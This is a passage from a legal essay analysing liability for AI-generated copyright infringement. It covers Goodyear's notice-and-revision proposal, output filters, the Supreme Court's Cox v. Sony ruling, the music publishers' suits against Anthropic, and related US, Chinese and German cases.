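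Courts have not clarified this middle ground. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* reports that a New York court refused OpenAI's request to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's summaries and sequels infringe authors' books. In October 2026, the judge in the Anthropic lyrics case suggested that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. A developer that receives a notice would have to guess the answers to questions that judges will not decide without a full hearing.

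The duty is most sensibly read as requiring a developer to reliably block close copies of the reported work, but not every output that resembles it. This reading would make the duty workable but would exclude many outputs like the one that prompted the essay.

### What filters and retraining can do

Technical measures show the same limit. A simple output filter compares the model's output with a stored collection of protected texts and blocks it if too many consecutive words match. This works well on recited lyrics, but it misses reworded versions and can block lawful quotation in a review. A filter broad enough to catch songs that merely resemble "Love Story" could also block songs for using Romeo, Juliet and the balcony, which Swift took from Shakespeare and anyone may use.

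The best recent evidence on how well such measures work comes from the two sides of the lyrics litigation, and neither is neutral. The publishers filed a second case in 2026, over more than 20,000 songs, and allege that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic replied in August that the complaint "lacks even a single example" of an infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November the judge dismissed the publishers' claims but allowed them to amend. Publishers with this much at stake would presumably have quoted a striking example if one were easy to get. That suggests the guardrails stop most word-for-word recitation, though this is only an inference from a gap in the complaint, and it doesn't extend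 to looser copies.

A filter can block a model's infringing outputs, but it doesn't change the model. In a 2026 case that the German collecting society GEMA brought against the music generator Suno, a Munich court found infringing copies in the model as well as in its outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in a lossy form. On that view, Suno could block every infringing output and still be infringing. US courts don't have to follow the Munich ruling, and Goodyear's rule is about outputs, but a rights holder who takes the German view will regard adding a filter as only a partial remedy.

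Retraining the model is a more thorough remedy. Anderson notes that developers can make memorisation less likely by removing duplicate copies of a work from the training data. However, retraining a large model in response to a single notice about one song would be far out of proportion, and the developer would have to find every page on which a fan had typed out the lyrics. Removing duplicates makes much more sense as a precaution before release, but notice-and-revision does not require it.

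### The infringements before the notice

Under Goodyear's rule, nobody is liable for the lyrics on Shane's screen, because Shane did not know of the infringement and Anthropic had not yet heard from the publisher. The same is true of every other copy Claude made before the notice arrived, however many there were. The DMCA gives hosting services a similar exemption, but the copyright owner can still pursue the person who uploaded the file. Under Goodyear's exemption, the owner has no one to pursue when the user is as innocent as Shane and keeps the lyrics to himself.

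An owner might try to shorten this period by sending Anthropic its whole catalogue in advance. That probably wouldn't satisfy Goodyear's test, which requires knowledge of a specific infringement, because a catalogue doesn't identify one. In March 2025, the judge in the lyrics case raised a related concern when she refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' works. She was troubled by the "seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the list, as quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. Her ruling was about training, but a filter also needs a definite list.

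### Deployers and open weights

So far Anthropic has both built the system and offered it to Shane. Two companies often split these roles, and National Law Review's *Copy That* (2026) warns that the risk can extend beyond an AI tool's maker to businesses that host, integrate or deploy it. Suppose Shane had used a greeting-card company's songwriting app, which runs on Claude. The publisher would write to the card company because its name is on the app. The card company could block prompts or screen outputs, but it couldn't retrain Claude, and the two companies would know different things.

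Lee and colleagues describe generative AI as a supply chain in which companies and users make legally significant choices at many stages. This fits Goodyear's rule well, because each company can answer for what it knew and what it could change. In the NFT article, Goodyear suggests that a service hosting a link to infringing material stored by another company could forward the notice to that company. A similar duty on the card company would bring the notice to the only firm able to revise the model, and would keep developers from remaining unaware of infringement because notices went only to their customers.

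Open-weight models are a harder case because a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The NFT article deals with a comparable problem, because nobody can delete an image stored on a blockchain. Goodyear answers it with a "simple measures" test, under which a platform that learns of an infringement must take whatever simple steps it can, such as removing the item from its marketplace, but is not liable for failing to do the impossible.

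Goodyear does not apply the test to open weights, but it extends to them fairly easily. The developer would stop distributing the faulty version, release a corrected one and tell known users to switch. Some users would keep the old version, which would go on producing the song.

This gives companies an awkward incentive to give up control of their models, because those that keep it can do far more after a notice and so owe far more. Anderson similarly complains that existing law may reward a lack of oversight. People use blockchains at least partly for their permanence, whereas a developer chooses whether to publish its model's weights, and a fair rule would take into account how carefully it tested the model before making that choice.

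### Negligence and alternative designs

The Texas professor who responded to Goodyear in Issues in Science and Technology would ask that question of every developer. The professor argues that strict liability would lead developers to take excessive precautions, because measures against infringement also block lawful uses, and a developer captures only part of the value of those uses. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a filter stops 100 infringing outputs that would each cost their owners $2, but also blocks 900 lawful outputs that are each worth $1 to users and only five cents to the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would install the filter, giving up $45 in revenue to avoid $200 in damages, even though users would lose $900 in value.

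Goodyear, on the other hand, considers a duty to respond to notices "too little" because it ignores the design choices developers make before anyone complains and treats a system-wide risk as a series of separate incidents. He therefore proposes negligence. Developers would avoid liability for infringing outputs if they had taken reasonable design precautions, a standard Goodyear says copyright law currently lacks.

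Anderson reaches a similar position through product liability, building on earlier work by Peter Menell and David Nimmer. A court would ask whether a different design was feasible for the developer at the time of release, and whether it would have reduced infringement enough to justify any loss of usefulness. Anderson would also consider the developer's conduct, including whether it attacked its own model to find weaknesses, filtered prompts and outputs, cut off repeat infringers, and let outside researchers study the model. Swift's publisher could argue, for example, that Anthropic should have removed duplicate lyrics before training, even if the publisher had never sent a notice.

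These standards also encourage precautions more than a knowledge test does. In October 2025 the judge in the lyrics case held that the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew Claude was producing their lyrics. The ruling, summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), treated the company's guardrails as a possible sign of that knowledge. A developer could conclude that it is safer not to check for infringing output, whereas under negligence the guardrails would count in its favour.

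Goodyear gives two reasons for acting after infringement occurs: outputs are unpredictable, and new companies would face costs. Both are also among his reasons against automatic liability. Unpredictability rules out a duty to prevent every infringement, but neither the professor nor Anderson proposes one. A developer can know that training on fifty copies of a hit song is risky without foreseeing Shane's prompt. Goodyear himself calls filtering an important practice.

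The second reason is stronger. Proving what was reasonable takes experts and years of litigation, and Anderson concedes that fast-moving technology and corporate secrecy would make it hard to establish which designs were available. A start-up may prefer a rule that lets it wait for a letter and then fix the problem. Anderson replies that fears of a chilling effect seem overblown given the money behind AI, which is true for Anthropic but less obviously so for its smaller rivals.

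But notice-and-revision would also burden them. A developer that receives a notice has the same incentive to over-block that Goodyear describes, unless the law requires only reasonable or "simple" measures, and then a court has to decide what those are. The music publishers' second lawsuit covers more than 20,000 songs. A start-up whose model had reproduced a tenth of them could receive 2,000 valid notices in its first week.

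## How court decisions bear on Goodyear's proposal

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that a company does not become a contributory infringer merely by continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. Under that ruling, a start-up that ignored all of the 2,000 notices would probably not be liable for contributory infringement in the United States. Goodyear published both the essay and *Infringing Information Architectures* before the decision.

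### The ruling in Cox v. Sony

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers, some of whom used it to share music files illegally. A monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, sent Cox more than 163,000 notices linking its subscribers' internet addresses to alleged infringements. Cox warned some subscribers and suspended others. The music companies said this was for show. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts their argument that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay their bills.

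A Virginia jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) lists 10,017 works, which makes the award just under $100,000 per work, an amount allowed only if the infringement is found to be wilful. The appeals court overturned the vicarious verdict but upheld the contributory one, and the Supreme Court then reversed on contributory liability as well.

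Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, the rule from *Grokster*, or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and an internet connection has lawful uses.

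Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. She would have kept the older material contribution test and left room for other kinds of secondary liability, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. Goodyear's first rule for developers, knowledge plus material contribution, depends on that test, and only these two justices supported keeping it.

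The Court also treated the DMCA's safe harbors purely as defences, which cannot themselves create duties or liability, as Batliner and Wilson (2026) explain in *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means*. Goodyear can still model notice-and-revision on the takedown procedure, but he cannot argue that Congress must have assumed an underlying duty to act on notices when it wrote that procedure.

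In *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* (2026), the copyright scholar Paul Goldstein calls the decision "ill-considered" and writes that the Court "took an axe to contributory liability", benefiting neither copyright owners nor users.

### Goodyear's intent and the Court's

Goodyear and the Court both say that secondary liability depends on intent, but they mean different things by "intent". Under Goodyear's definition, a provider must first become aware of a particular alleged infringement. Cox met this condition because, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), the Court accepted that the notices showed Cox knew what its subscribers were doing.

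Under Goodyear's proposal, the provider must then act, or fail to act, in a way that is substantially certain to further the infringement. Cox kept serving accounts that had drawn repeated notices, and it was almost certain that some would infringe again. Goodyear could reasonably conclude that Cox intended those infringements, but the Court concluded that Cox did not, because supplying a service to someone who will misuse it is neither inducing infringement nor selling a service tailored to it.

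Cox's position was closer to Anthropic's than YouTube's is. The notices to Cox concerned past downloads, and the music companies wanted Cox to prevent future ones, much as notice-and-revision would require of Anthropic. If anything, Cox knew more, because each notice identified an account that might infringe again, while Anthropic could not know which user would next receive a version of "Love Story".

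Cox's strongest remedy was to disconnect a whole household from the internet, while Anthropic could add one song to a filter. This difference favours Goodyear. Under the old law, the ease of that fix would have counted heavily against a company that did nothing. But the new test depends on what the provider intended, and failing to use an easy remedy is still only inaction. Congress could enact notice-and-revision as a statute. Without one, a court would struggle to base it on contributory infringement.

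The court decisions leave Goodyear's inducement rule almost unchanged. Ignoring notices might help to prove a developer's purpose, as the lack of filters did in *Grokster*, as long as there was other evidence.

The "tailored to infringement" route also covers a developer whose system is almost guaranteed to infringe most of the time. Goodyear would already hold that developer liable as a direct infringer, and after *Cox* it could be a contributory infringer too. A model built only to reproduce one singer's catalogue might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot would not.

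### Whether Cox protects a service that makes the copy

Cox, an internet provider, carried files that its subscribers had chosen, from computers it did not own. Because Claude writes the lyrics itself, it is fair to ask whether the ruling about Cox should protect Anthropic at all.

The AI Journal's *The Supreme Court just saved AI* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the Court "quietly built a fortress" around AI innovation by reducing companies' liability for what their users do. Companies that do more than provide internet access have also relied on the ruling. Two days after it came out, the social network X told a Nashville court that music publishers' remaining theories of liability against it "fail as a matter of law", according to *The United States Supreme Court Room*.

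In its report on a suit by authors against Meta, MLex says *Cox* may be of limited use where plaintiffs complain about the company's own copying, but could matter more in cases about chatbot outputs. The complaint against Meta concerned its own copying, through the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent.

Whether *Cox* applies to Anthropic depends on who the direct infringer is. If Shane or Claude made the copy, any claim against Anthropic is about someone else's infringement, and the wording of the holding is broad enough to cover a company that provides an AI service. If Anthropic made the copy, *Cox* doesn't apply, because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a direct infringer intended to infringe.

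Swift's lawyers could try to avoid this choice by citing *Ben Hur*, where the film company supplied the work itself, as Anthropic arguably does through Claude. But the film company also advertised the showings, so a court could easily treat the case as an early example of inducement.

### What Cox does to the fiction

Before *Cox*, the fiction that Claude is the direct infringer gave Swift a way to hold Anthropic liable for contributory infringement if it ignored her notice. Now the notice achieves little. Unless Anthropic encouraged infringement, she has nobody to recover from for the lyrics on a user's screen, whether they appeared before or after the notice, because Anthropic is not contributorily liable and Claude cannot pay.

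Goodyear wanted to protect developers from automatic liability but also wanted them to fix problems they knew about. With his first rule gone, adopting the rest of his proposal would bring developers close to immunity.

Vicarious liability is the main exception, because it requires no intent and *Cox* did not narrow it. Goodyear leaves it out of his rules for AI, but it may now be the best way for a copyright owner to benefit from his fiction, at least if the owner can tie the developer's profits to the infringement.

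### The shift towards direct liability

Copyright owners can instead argue that the developer is the direct infringer. Copyhype quotes the law professor Guy Rub, who predicted shortly after *Cox* that plaintiffs "might lean more heavily on direct liability" and that courts would have to revisit volition. The lawyer Aaron Moss expects volition to shape the next phase of AI litigation, which concerns outputs.

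Copyhype goes further and argues that courts *should* loosen the volition requirement. When the *Netcom* court first excused an internet provider from direct liability, it noted that the provider might still be secondarily liable. Justice Scalia wrote similarly in his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) that the requirement's purpose was "not to excuse defendants from accountability, but to channel the claims" into the right category. If the Court has now closed off most secondary liability, that justification is much weaker. Copyhype would have courts ask who proximately caused the copying, and accept that several parties may have done so, including whoever designed and ran the automated system.

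This account of where the volition requirement came from is persuasive, but judges may not act on it. A court could reasonably object that the Supreme Court, in narrowing one kind of liability, did not intend for lower courts to reach the same result by widening another. Appeals courts have also kept the volition requirement despite earlier criticism.

*Aereo* gives copyright owners some help. Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet, using a separate antenna for each subscriber who chose a programme. The majority held that the company itself performed the programmes, even though subscribers started the streams, and did not mention volition. But the majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to the cable companies that Congress had brought within the Copyright Act in 1976, and a chatbot does not resemble a cable company.

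Copyhype also says that looser rules would not expose everyone to liability, because the DMCA safe harbors protect against direct as well as secondary claims. That protection should help YouTube more than Anthropic, which would have trouble bringing generated lyrics within a safe harbor.

### Concord v. Anthropic

This shift occurred within the music publishers' first lawsuit against Anthropic. Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued in October 2023 over 499 songs, claiming direct, contributory and vicarious infringement. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the two secondary claims but let the publishers amend them. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, the publishers' allegation that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics was not enough to show that any third party had infringed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025)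 reported that the publishers had also failed to show that Anthropic knew of any infringement by users.

The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 the judge allowed both claims to go ahead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) treats Claude's users as the direct infringers for these claims. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a request for their lyrics set off a guardrail, and that it had studied cases in which the guardrails failed. Anthropic denied these allegations, but the judge had to assume they were true at that stage, and she inferred from them that Anthropic knew of specific infringements.

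She applied the older test, under which a computer system's operator is liable if it knows of specific infringing material and could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, but keeps providing access. Notice-and-revision closely resembles this test. Less than six months later, *Cox* removed most of the support for it.

On vicarious liability, the judge accepted that Anthropic might have a direct financial interest in the infringement. The publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid when users asked for their lyrics and again when Claude's programming interface produced them. They also alleged that including their lyrics in the training text made Claude more attractive to customers. This second theory favors copyright owners, since the owner of almost any work in the training data could argue that it made the model slightly better. If other courts accepted it, developers would face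 vicarious liability far more often than Goodyear's proposal assumes.

No court will test it in this case. On April 20, 2026, less than four weeks after *Cox*, the publishers gave notice that they were dropping both secondary claims "with prejudice", which means they cannot bring them again. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) does not explain why. *Cox* is the most likely reason they dropped the contributory claim, but it did not require them to drop the vicarious one. Perhaps they preferred to seek judgment on the simpler theory that Anthropic copies the lyrics itself. In March, they had already argued in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that Claude's recitations of their lyrics are "a one-for-one substitute" for licensed copies.

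In its answer, filed the same day as the notice, Anthropic argues that whoever writes the prompt is the direct infringer. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic also says the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. If Anthropic is right about who makes the copy, the publishers' agents made those copies, and a copyright owner can hardly complain of copies it authorised. The publishers no longer have any secondary claim against Anthropic over outputs prompted by genuine users, so Anthropic would owe nothing for those either.

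The publishers' theory makes Anthropic the infringer and Anthropic's makes the user the infringer, so neither assigns that role to Claude. The judge had not decided between the two theories when she heard argument in October 2026. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her difficulty is understandable, because who caused the copying may differ between a word-for-word recitation that a user requested and an accidental resemblance like Shane's.

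The publishers' second suit, filed in January 2026, is mainly about Anthropic's alleged use of BitTorrent to download lyrics from pirate libraries. After *Cox*, the publishers moved the contributory claim from the company to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests that they did so to focus on the two men's own intent, about which they had testimony from another case.

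Amodei then asked the court to dismiss a separate claim that he had infringed directly, arguing that he had copied nothing himself. The publishers replied that an executive who authorises or directs copying is directly liable, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). The same dispute arose in *ABKCO v. Sagan*, where the New York appeals court sided with the man who only gave instructions. The distinction matters more now because a defendant who persuades a court to call his conduct contributory also gets the benefit of *Cox*. Law360 reported that in November the judge dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei in this second suit but allowed the publishers to amend them. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims over its own torrenting and training, and Amodei had not challenged the contributory claim,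 so the ruling presumably left those claims in place.

### Midjourney and the rulings abroad

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in a California federal court in June 2025. They complained that it produced pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek when subscribers asked for them. The studios compare the service to a vending machine for unauthorised copies and say that Midjourney is the direct infringer. They also claim secondary infringement, in case the court decides that the subscribers made the copies.

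Goodyear would probably call those subscribers the direct infringers, since someone who types "Darth Vader" intends to get an image of Darth Vader. Midjourney's liability would then depend on his two rules. The studios say they wrote to the company before suing and that it did not stop the copying. Notice-and-revision would penalise such inaction. *Cox* gives Midjourney a good defence to that part of the case, but a weaker one against evidence that it promoted its service with pictures of the studios' characters. *Cox* would not help Midjourney at all if the court accepts the vending machine comparison.

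Courts outside the United States have been more willing to hold the company directly responsible. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website that let users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The operator was a deployer rather than a developer, because it had not trained the image model and got access to it from another company. The court still held that the operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered the operator to prevent further infringing pictures, for example by blocking keywords. But it refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not done the training.

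That order resembles what notice-and-revision would require of a deployer, though the operator also had to pay for past infringements. The operator had no complaints procedure, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated, and the court based the damages partly on this lack of care. That reasoning is closer to the negligence standard that Goodyear's Texas critic proposed than to a test of knowledge.

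In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided in November 2025, a Munich court considered the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to produce. The court instead held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had chosen the training data and had built, trained and operated the models, and because the prompts were too simple to have determined the lyrics.

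German courts have no volition requirement like the American one, so the ruling is not a precedent for Judge Lee. But it directly counters Goodyear's claim that the developer does not determine the expression. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible even though the users had asked for a particular song, which is a more specific request than Shane's for a love song.
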